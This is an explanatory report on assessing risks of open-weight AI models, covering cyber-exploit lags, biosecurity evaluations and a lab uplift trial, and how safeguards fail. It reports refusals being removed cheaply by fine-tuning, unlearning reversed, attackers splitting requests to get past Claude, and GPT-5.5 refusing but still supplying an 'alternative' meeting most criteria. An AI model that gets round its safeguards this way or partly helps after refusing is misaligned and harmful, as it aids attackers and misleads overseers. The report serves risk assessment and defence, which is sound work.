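The lag also depends on which models and release dates an evaluator uses. CAISI's comparison included US models that only vetted users could access, and leaving them out would shorten the lag. An evaluator could also date GLM-5.3 from Z.AI's announcement or from the publication of the weights, which Z.AI delayed by two weeks for safety work.

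Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. The forum post *how far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones underestimated the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that poor hosting of open-weight models can make the gap look larger than it is.

Estimates of general ability are a poor substitute for cyber tests. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026, which is shorter than its estimate for cyber ability. The cyber lag seems to have narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025. A developer that promises defenders several months of warning should use the shortest credible estimate for the skill in question, because attackers will benefit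 as soon as one open-weight model catches up.

### A step change or an acceleration

Anthropic argues that building a serious exploit used to take scarce experts a long time, but that anyone can now download GLM-5.3 to do much of the work. Fasano and colleagues judge that the model's weak safeguards "significantly increase" the capabilities available to malicious actors. In their simulated tests, simple methods bypassed those safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude. Anthropic sells Claude, so it benefits from this comparison, but Epoch also encountered no refusals from GLM-5.3.

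By contrast, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He expected more security incidents, but as existing problems accelerating rather than a sudden jump.

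On 30 October, Lambert returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). In the intervening weeks, researchers had disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities, including some in GitLab, that people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it and was not a cyber expert. He also doubted that "fine" was the right word for a period in which the software industry would have to make expensive changes to how it works.

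He expects less harm mainly because an exploit is only one part of an attack. To profit from Epoch's Firefox exploit, a criminal would still have to set up a malicious website, get people to visit it, and make money from the stolen files without being caught. If those steps are the main obstacle for most criminals, cheaper exploits may not lead to many more successful attacks.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe accepts that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but his conclusion is more worrying. He expects attackers to use privately run models throughout an operation, with a few people supervising teams of AI agents as they break into networks and spread through them. If he is right, a test that measures only exploit-building will miss much of the added risk. A more useful test would compare how many whole operations a small group could run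 with and without the model.

The evidence from the autumn is inconclusive. A month without a disaster is a short time, since criminals need to learn to use a new tool and victims may not discover a break-in for months. But a disclosure shows only that someone has found a flaw, often so that the developer can fix it, not that anyone has exploited it. Disclosures had also risen before GLM-5.3 existed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted a spike after Mythos Preview in July. Black October may therefore reflect defenders using closed models as much as attackers using open ones.

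### Gains for defenders

Defenders can use the same skills to find flaws before attackers do. Through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, selected organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before comparable models were public. Open-weight models make this possible for defenders whom no company has selected. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to Axios. Z.AI also offers to scan open-source projects for flaws. This helps maintainers who cannot afford a security team, and it helps Z.AI present its release as a benefit to defenders.

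A defender gains little from finding a flaw until users have installed the fix. Epoch's Firefox study shows that the fix can help attackers in the meantime, so faster discovery could leave people who update slowly worse off. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and then release them quickly. They do not say whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

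Assessors need to consider who can act on such advice. A browser company can update hundreds of millions of computers within days, whereas a hospital may run equipment that is hard to update. Estimates of the benefits to defenders should therefore count the flaws that defenders are likely to fix in time, rather than all those they could find.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In one of the best-documented attacks with AI, in September 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude, a closed model, against technology companies and government agencies. People did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025). The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the operation into requests that looked harmless. Claude's resistance to the simple methods in Anthropic's 2026 tests therefore doesn't rule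 out misuse by a determined group.

In August 2026, the security company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This comes closer to a case of open-weight misuse, but the attackers may not have used downloaded weights. Axios's account of the attack does not name the model, and open-source agent software can call a closed model.

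The model is also unknown in the incidents that worried Lambert in October, which included a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the trading platform Binance. He points out that the crypto industry has a long history of such thefts, so these thefts are a poor guide to whether AI has increased the harm. An assessor should keep cases like these separate from confirmed misuse and not count them as evidence against open weights until investigators identify the model.

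Investigators may never identify an open-weight model used in an attack, because no provider has logs from a model running on the attacker's own machines. Attacks that use closed models are therefore more likely to become public, and a count of known cases will understate the share that involves open weights.

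## Testing for biological and chemical misuse

To estimate how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators test it on parts of the task and use harmless substitutes for dangerous materials. They cannot check a full plan by carrying it out, because making the weapon would create the danger that the test is meant to prevent. In cyber testing, by contrast, a security researcher can check whether an exploit works by running it on an isolated computer.

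They also have almost no history to check those estimates against. Computer break-ins happen every day, so an analyst can compare what models do in tests with what attackers achieve. Biological attacks that kill many people are so rare that nobody knows whether a model that scores 50 per cent on a virology test makes such an attack more likely than a model that scores 30 per cent. Small errors in the estimates matter a great deal. If an attack would kill a million people, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in its yearly probability changes the expected deaths by 1,000 a year.

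Developers of closed models have often responded to this uncertainty by adding safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did so for models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. According to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Developers who publish a model's weights can't rely on filters and account checks, so failing to rule out such help should count more heavily against release.

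Chemical weapons need separate tests, because a good result in biology doesn't show that a model is safe in chemistry. A poison doesn't spread from person to person, so the scale of an attack depends much more on how much someone can make and deliver. There is little public evidence on chemistry. For example, BioTIER is a set of 542 prompts for checking which requests models refuse, and SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists chemical, radiological and nuclear topics only as future additions.

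### From written questions to laboratory trials

Written knowledge tests are the cheapest to run because a program can mark the answers. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, automatically marked question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These tests make models easy to compare, but a high score shows only that a model can recall information, much of which may already be in textbooks.

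Tests of laboratory troubleshooting come closer to measuring the help a novice would need. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical virology, many of them about experiments that have gone wrong. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0 per cent and outperformed every expert who had taken the test.

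These are still written questions, though, and whoever wrote them had already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms. A novice at a laboratory bench may not realise that anything is wrong.

In agent tasks, the model has to do the work on a computer. SecureBio's ABC-Bench includes designing DNA fragments and writing code for a laboratory robot, and GPT-5.5 did better on it than the median human expert. These tasks test whether a model can carry out several steps correctly, but only steps that can be done on a computer.

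Refusals make all these scores harder to interpret. On SecureBio's test about selected human pathogens, Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of the questions but outscored GPT-5.5 on those it answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers would give Opus 4 a low score even if it could have answered the questions correctly, while excluding them would base its score on a small and possibly easy sample.

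A model may refuse a request and still provide much of what was asked for. In one planning task, GPT-5.5 refused in every run, then often offered an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original task. Evaluators can avoid much of the difficulty refusals create by testing a helpful-only variant of the model.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model as they like and judge whether its answers would be useful. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours testing GPT-5.5 this way. The model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a study that had not yet been published, so it is unlikely to have been repeating something it had read. It also misinterpreted a paper and repeated the error until an expert pointed it out.

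SecureBio concluded that the model's tendency to withhold practical details probably limited its value to novices, but that the model might still help experienced people with planning. Conversations like these can reveal abilities that no one thought to test for. But they are hard to repeat, and an expert will notice mistakes that would mislead a beginner.

Only a controlled trial with people can measure uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without a model, then compare what the groups achieve.

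### The 2026 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

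All participants received four hours of training in using language models and were then randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 participants could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone towards stated goals over 39 four-hour sessions. They received no instructions on how to reach the goals and could make as many attempts as they liked.

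The trial's three core tasks were, in sequence, growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, which researchers use in gene therapy and is not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The models seemed most useful for growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of people with them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without. If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and would arise by chance less often.

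Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model that accounted for task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74, a reduction of about a quarter, to 2.62. They put the probability that the models helped at all at 85.5 per cent. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

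The people with models also tended to get further before they stopped. More of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. This matters for an assessment because someone who has got past the early steps may finish if they have more time than the trial allowed.

The participants' records help explain why expert-level scores led to so little practical success. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task, and beginners would have struggled to spot these errors. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because handling techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

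### What the trial can and cannot rule out

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. Even a 2.62-fold increase, the upper end of the interval, would raise the completion rate for the core sequence only from 6.6 to about 17 per cent.

But an increase of that size would be serious, and the trial can't rule out a somewhat smaller one. The two groups' results on the core sequence differ by about one person. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. Experts and practised forecasters had also predicted much higher rates than participants achieved. A new trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of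 detecting an increase from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

The conditions also differed from those a real attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and never had to combine the steps into one project. Some of the tasks were also simpler than their real equivalents. But an attacker could work more than four hours a day, study at home and ask other people for help. The trial also provides no evidence about trained biologists, who might use a model mainly for planning.

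One of the study's two main funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has an interest in the study finding little uplift. The other, Sentinel Bio, works to prevent biological threats. Each had one representative on the advisory board and a say in parts of the design. Hong and colleagues limited any influence by registering their plan in advance and hiding the group assignments from the analysts.

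### Why newer models need a new trial

The participants had little time with the newest models, as GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. Models have improved considerably since. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any earlier model on three of four knowledge tests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Hong and colleagues add that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, which was one of the main weaknesses in the trial.

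Higher scores don't guarantee more help in the laboratory, however. The trial's participants could use o3, which had already outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on the troubleshooting test when the trial began. If going from a search engine to o3 made so little difference to completion rates, going from o3 to a slightly better model might make little difference too. But a model might also become much more useful to beginners once it stops making mistakes they can't detect, and only a new trial can show which of these is true.

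For a decision about open weights, the trial should have at least three groups: people with the internet alone, people with the best open-weight model already published, and people with the new model in its helpful-only form. Comparing the last two groups would show what the release adds. Participants should also have more than four hours of practice with AI.

A developer would have to start such a trial early. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks for the laboratory work and published six months after it ended, but SecureBio estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months. At that pace, results from a trial begun on the day a closed model was released would come out after an equally capable open-weight model had appeared. Laboratories could shorten the delay by sharing early results privately with developers that plan to publish weights.

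### Open-weight models released in 2026

GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, has more public biology results than the open-weight models that came soon after it. The non-profit SaferAI found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biological tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications.

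The missing refusals are less informative than they sound, because many dual-use questions are ones a virologist might reasonably ask. GPT-5.5 also refused none of the questions on the Virology Capabilities Test when OpenAI's outer filters were off. The finding about capability matters more to an assessor, because removing refusals from open weights is far easier than adding knowledge the model lacks.

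CAISI tested how readily GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biological questions. The model complied more often than US models and gave more detail, but it complied less often than the other Chinese models tested. Publicly available jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI ran the US models with their public filters on, so the comparison reflects what an ordinary user could get from each service, not differences in the models' weights alone.

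CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a confident, detailed but wrong answer would have counted as full compliance. The results therefore show how willing GLM-5.2 is to help, but not how useful that help would be. CAISI also did not test a version of the model without refusals. According to CAISI, Z.AI reported no results of its own on safeguards for GLM-5.2.

| Model | Published evidence | What it leaves open |
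|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | SaferAI's capability comparison; CAISI's test of compliance and detail | Accuracy of the answers CAISI collected; uplift to people |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's general science tests, with scores within about a point of GLM-5.2's | Skill at tasks relevant to weapons |
| Kimi K3 | The joint British and American assessment, which covers cyber only | All biological and chemical misuse |
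| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI's scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench | All biological and chemical misuse |

UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI used the two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights to evaluate the model with vetted security partners. That was a sensible precaution against cyberattacks, but judging whether a model can troubleshoot a virology experiment requires different expertise.

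An assessor should treat a missing result as an unknown risk, not a low one. If SecureBio's four-month estimate holds for biology, an open-weight model from August 2026 would be about as capable as GPT-5.5, which beat all the experts on the virology test in April. Evaluators could replace this extrapolation with a measurement by running the same tests on the published weights. SecureBio now publishes its scores for models from nine companies on a dashboard, so an outsider needn't rely on the developer for all of this evidence.

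Open-weight models as a group do poorly on refusal tests. SecureBio gave the BioTIER prompts to 52 open and closed models. The prompts include 398 that a model should refuse from the general public and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts, while the most cautious closed model refused nearly all of them. Almost every model answered nearly all the harmless prompts, so models did not need low refusal rates to be useful to ordinary biologists.

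### Models trained on biological data

Some of the models that matter most for biology are biological foundation models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text and can't hold a conversation. They can predict how a change to a sequence will affect a protein, or propose new sequences, and scientists use them to design medicines and enzymes. Several have open weights, including Evo 2, which is trained on DNA.

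Bio-foundation models can't answer questions in English, so tests written for chatbots can't measure their hazards. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence, or how severe a disease a virus causes. Evaluators can repeat the tests after an attempt to remove dangerous abilities to see whether it worked.

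The people who could misuse these models also differ from the novices in the laboratory trial. Using a predicted sequence takes biological training and a laboratory, so the main concern is that a specialist might achieve something previously out of reach. A trial that measures whether beginners can grow cells won't detect this.

Language models may widen that group by operating the specialised tools for people who can't. SecureBio's ABLE test uses nine tasks from a protein design project to measure whether an agent can do this. GPT-5.5 showed a strong understanding of the tools but refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol did well at such projects and at recreating published biological AI tools. Assessors therefore need to test an open-weight language model together with the biological models that people can already download.

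Some developers try to reduce the danger by leaving certain data out of training. Evo 2's developers, for example, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. This also makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers who study those viruses.

Anyone with the weights and suitable public data can also train the model further. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites research showing that this partly restores Evo 2's missing abilities, and concludes that leaving data out of training slows or deters people more than it blocks them. Retraining has historically taken time and skill, but a language model that can rebuild biological software could supply some of that skill. An assessor should therefore test a filtered model both as released and after retraining.

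### Knowledge, skill, materials and intent

Researchers disagree about which obstacle prevents most biological attacks. A capable open-weight model removes much of the protection if that obstacle is knowledge, but may add little risk if it is hands-on skill, access to materials or the rarity of people who want to cause mass death.

The concern that AI models give people dangerous knowledge rests largely on tests done at a computer. In the March 2026 study that Zhang describes, novices using a model were roughly four times as accurate as those using a search engine. In the laboratory, the estimated improvement was about 1.4-fold. The studies used different tasks, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that much of the gain on written tasks is lost when people have to do the physical work.

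The laboratory trial only partly supports the view that hands-on skill is the main obstacle. Growing cells was expected to be hard because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. Assembling DNA proved much harder than expected, and the models failed there partly because they supplied incorrect sequences. Better models could correct that error without users gaining any hands-on skill.

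Materials are harder to get where suppliers check their customers and orders. The trial couldn't measure how much harder, because the researchers provided everything. A model might also help someone get round those checks, which is why SecureBio includes DNA screening in its agent tests. Its results suggest that assessors shouldn't treat screening as a fixed defence, and suppliers may need to improve their checks as models improve.

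Intent limits the number of capable attackers, but greater skill can still raise it. If 500 people in the world wanted to start a pandemic and one in 1,000 of them could do the work, the expected number of capable attackers would be 0.5. If the trial's 1.4-fold improvement carried over to the whole project, the number would rise to 0.7, and at the upper end of the interval it would rise to 1.3. The 500 and the one in 1,000 are invented, and nobody knows the real figures. But someone who believes that very few people have the intent can still reasonably worry about a model that makes more of them capable.

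*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper et al., Belfer Center, 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur. Writing them down in advance prevents anyone from adjusting the explanation to fit the event. But the predictions are hard to score until an attack happens, and a single attack could be unusual.

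Failed plots would provide evidence sooner. Investigators could record what training the plotters had, whether they used an open or closed model, what it helped them do and where they got stuck. If novices had the right instructions but couldn't keep their cells alive, that would support the view that hands-on skill is the obstacle. If novices mastered the laboratory work with a model's help and failed only because a supplier refused their order, that would be strong evidence against relying on inexperience to keep people safe.

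## How much protection built-in safeguards give after release

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make removal burdensome. An assessor should therefore rate a safeguard by the money, time, data and skill needed to remove it. Often only one person needs to do this, since others can download the altered copy.

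### Trained refusals

Refusals are cheap to remove. Anthropic estimated the computing cost for GLM-5.3 at about $4,400, and altered copies appeared publicly within days. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives a figure of about $1,200 for the same model. The difference hardly matters to an assessor, because many people can use a single altered copy. If 1,000 people download one that cost $4,400 to alter, that is $4.40 per person.

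Ahmed reports that the released version of GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, but that a version Anthropic altered refused only 6 per cent of them. Kumari reports that the altered version could still do most of its normal work. Although Anthropic competes with Z.AI, the result is easy to believe because Hugging Face hosts thousands of similar derivatives.

Ahmed also points out that running the altered full-size model takes an enormous amount of computing power. That is an obstacle for an amateur, but it comes from the model's size and would exist even if the model had never refused anything. An assessor should count it once, under the computing power needed to run the model, and not as a benefit of the refusals.

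Refusals still work on people who use the unaltered model through an ordinary app and don't look for another version. They may stop someone acting on impulse. But they give a developer very little time to warn defenders, since the altered copies of GLM-5.3 appeared within days.

### Filters shipped with the weights

The UK AI Security Institute's review of available measures, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, describes filters published alongside a model as trivial to disable. According to the review, they are still useful against accidents and unsophisticated users, and for companies that want safeguards to build into their products.

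Unlike refusals, a separate filter stays intact when someone changes the main model. If a hosting company screens everything that passes through its service, a customer who uploads a model without refusals still has to get past the filter. The filter's value therefore depends on how many hosts run it. Before release, a developer can ask the largest hosts to do so. They are more likely to agree if the filter is cheap to run and rarely blocks harmless requests, so its false-alarm rate affects safety as well as convenience. A risk assessment should not count the filter as protection against someone who runs the model on their own machines.

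### Removing knowledge after training

A model that refuses to discuss a subject still contains knowledge of it. Unlearning methods are meant to remove that knowledge from a finished model. One method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), retrains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces scrambled internal signals while other text is processed as before. Another, circuit breaking, works similarly.

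Circuit breaking and unlearning work well until someone tampers with the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared circuit breaking with leaving hazardous material out of the training data, and found that the two suppressed knowledge about equally well in an unmodified model. But circuit breaking seems to leave the knowledge in the weights, where further training can recover it. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to reverse unlearning.

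Fine-tuning can restore hidden knowledge even when the examples are unrelated to the dangerous subject. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Honest users could therefore restore hidden knowledge by accident, just as they can weaken refusals. An assessor should test the model as it was before unlearning and use that score to estimate what an attacker could obtain.

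### Training meant to resist tampering

Some researchers try to make the protection hard to remove. One approach is to simulate hostile fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. The inventors of such methods often report that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack defences of this kind, even the best withstand only several hundred training steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually made after a small batch of examples.

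Qi and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that small changes to the test attack, such as different training settings, defeated defences that their inventors had reported as resistant. The inventors may have trained a defence against one particular attack and then tested it against a very similar one. An attacker can try other settings and keep the best result.

A model may also resist tampering because the safeguard has damaged it. TAR, a well-known method, performed poorly against fine-tuning in outside tests, and O'Brien and colleagues cite findings that it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. They left it out of their own comparison partly for that reason. An assessor should treat a model as having no defence until people who want to break its defence have tried and failed.

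### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Filtering the training data is meant to keep a model from learning something in the first place, so that an attacker has to teach it from the beginning instead of uncovering what is already there. *Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public test of this idea. In it, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They filtered the data for some models but not others, so that they could directly compare otherwise similar models.

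The filter targeted knowledge that stands in for expertise in biological weapons, including dual-use virology and the genetic modification of viruses. It worked in two stages:

- A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects. A program then searched the training data for documents with at least two of the terms. About 92 per cent of the web documents passed and needed no further check.
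- A small classifier, trained to distinguish hazardous documents from ordinary biology, could then review the rest and return the harmless ones. It used less than 1 per cent of the computing that went into training the model.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, 8.42 per cent of the web documents. A milder version used the classifier in the last part of training, which reduced the share of documents removed there from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent.

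The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that required them to judge each possible answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in reading comprehension, everyday reasoning or general knowledge outside biology, but they acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. The models were also fairly weak, trained only until the unfiltered one answered half the questions on a biology test correctly, so the tests might not have shown a small loss of advanced skill.

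#### How much hostile training it withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the full collection of hazardous documents twice. The filtered models were still resistant after about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The test ended there, so it does not show how much more training would have overcome their resistance.

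The attack needs little money. It ran for about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost about $100 in total at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at very little extra cost.

*Deep Ignorance* predicts that data would be the greater obstacle for an attacker. The documents and test questions it used cost their creators more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. This argument is reasonable for knowledge that experts have never written down, but weaker for anything in published papers, and the attack data included papers. The $200,000 also paid for test questions, which an attacker does not need. *Deep Ignorance* leaves open how much effort a dangerous dataset would take and how well training on it would work.

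#### When the missing information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and put the relevant summary in each prompt. The filtered models answered well. An agent with a search tool could find such passages without the user's help.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the information gains little from having a model read it. That holds for a single fact, but less so for a long project that requires the model to find, compare and apply many sources. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model that lacks knowledge of a field might also search it badly. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. An assessor could test it by giving a filtered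 and an unfiltered model the same search tools and the same multi-step task.

Circuit breaking made the models worse at using hazardous passages in the prompt, so it covered part of the gap that filtering left. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the answer in the prompt. A single round of fine-tuning can weaken two safeguards at once, so their combined protection can be weaker than their separate success rates suggest. Two safeguards that each stop 90 per cent of attackers would together stop 99 per cent only if they failed independently.

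The team also tried training models on false information about biological threats. This training did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even wrong text made them more familiar with the subject.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering training data works best on precise facts that appear in only a small part of it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why their filtering suppressed knowledge about biological threats, while other teams had little success using it against toxic language. A model can produce abusive text without specialist knowledge, but it can't easily infer the result of a virology experiment.

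The skills needed for hacking are spread through ordinary programming material. To find a memory error in a browser, a model has to read unfamiliar code, understand how programs store data and use debugging tools, all of which paying customers want it to do. Filtering out enough of this material to prevent a model from building exploits would probably also make it a poor programmer, and the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* notes that such losses can conflict with a developer's commercial aims. Casper and colleagues list the separation of offensive from defensive cyber skills as an unsolved problem.

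Filtering is less effective against cyber misuse for two further reasons. First, reteaching a model biology takes documents or expert help, but a program can check automatically whether an exploit worked, so an attacker can train a model on security puzzles using its own successful attempts. Second, much of what a hacker needs to know is in the target's code, which goes into the prompt anyway. A developer could still leave out narrow material such as collections of malware, but an assessor should not expect this to make a strong programming model like GLM-5.3 bad at cyberattacks.

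### Does filtering work in larger models?

No public replication of *Deep Ignorance* with a larger model seems to exist. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in that study, so applying the result to a leading open-weight model is a large extrapolation.

The newer experiments used smaller models and gave mixed results. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Rathi and Radford on models with up to 1.8 billion weights, in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. This is encouraging, but it only describes what a model knows before anyone tampers with it.

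In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much training it took to undo the filtering, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights, then fine-tuned each one on medical papers until it predicted other medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. Filtering alone gave little resistance by this measure, and the resistance did not increase with model size. The smallest model needed 130,000 tokens of fine-tuning and the largest 100,000, roughly the length of a short book.

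Glarou and Jaggi also tested a stronger method. Once every 50 training steps, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the medical documents that the filter had removed. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. General performance barely changed, although the model lost a little more ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine. The method slows tampering but doesn't make it hard, because two million tokens is still a small amount of text, perhaps 15 to 20 books.

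Developers can also filter too little. Casper and colleagues cite gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective, perhaps because the biology data that OpenAI left in taught the model much of the same material. They add that larger models may learn more from each document, so a filter that worked on a small model might leave too much in for a large one. Developers rarely state in model reports how much data they removed, so outsiders often can't tell how thorough the filtering was.

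Another technique is meant to concentrate the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out that this yields two models from one training run, and that the developer could give the complete one to trusted users. Vaccine researchers would be obvious candidates.

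### How durability claims go wrong

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues) reports that filtering withstood 305 million tokens of hostile training, while *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi) reports that it failed after 100,000. Both figures can be right because the papers used different tests. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer questions about specific hazards. *DETER* tested how well it predicted medical text in general, which a model may get better at partly by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers. An assessor who doesn't know which test produced a figure could badly misjudge how much protection filtering gives.

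Results are also hard to compare because researchers use different units. If each step uses 16 examples, 300 steps use 4,800 examples, so a claim of "thousands of examples" and an outside finding of "several hundred steps" may describe similar resistance. Casper and colleagues note that researchers also count tokens, computing power and human effort, with no agreed standard. For a release decision, the most useful measure is the total resources an attacker needs, including those needed to obtain the data.

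Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. On WMDP-Bio, the test from which *Deep Ignorance* took its questions, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. Otherwise, a model that had only learned to guess well could appear to have recovered dangerous knowledge.

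A fair test also needs a comparison model trained without the filter. Retraining improved some of Evo 2's hazardous abilities, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so the experiment can't show how much of the protection was lost.

Besides fine-tuning, merging a model with another or compressing it can also weaken its safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues. They add that researchers have not tested tamper-resistant methods against these changes in any depth. *Deep Ignorance* found that one attack on the model's internal signals worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues accept that different attacks would probably extract more than theirs did.

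### What UK AISI recommends

The UK AI Security Institute's ratings are the best guesses of its safeguards researchers. They rate two measures most highly, curating the training data to reduce the risk of the release and auditing the model with full access to its weights to measure the risk that remains. They rate tamper-resistant fine-tuning much lower, since someone can undo current methods in a few minutes with dozens of examples. Documentation, staged release, customer checks, withdrawing a dangerous model and tools for tracing derivatives can all help, but none offers a firm guarantee. The institute also lists the option of not publishing a high-risk model's weights, which it calls a strong defence against many of the risks.

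The high rating for data curation relies heavily on *Deep Ignorance*, which the institute helped to produce. Stephen Casper and Kyle O'Brien led that study and are also the first two names on the list of open problems. The result may still be right, but an assessor who finds that all three documents agree should not count them as three independent opinions.

### What remains unsolved

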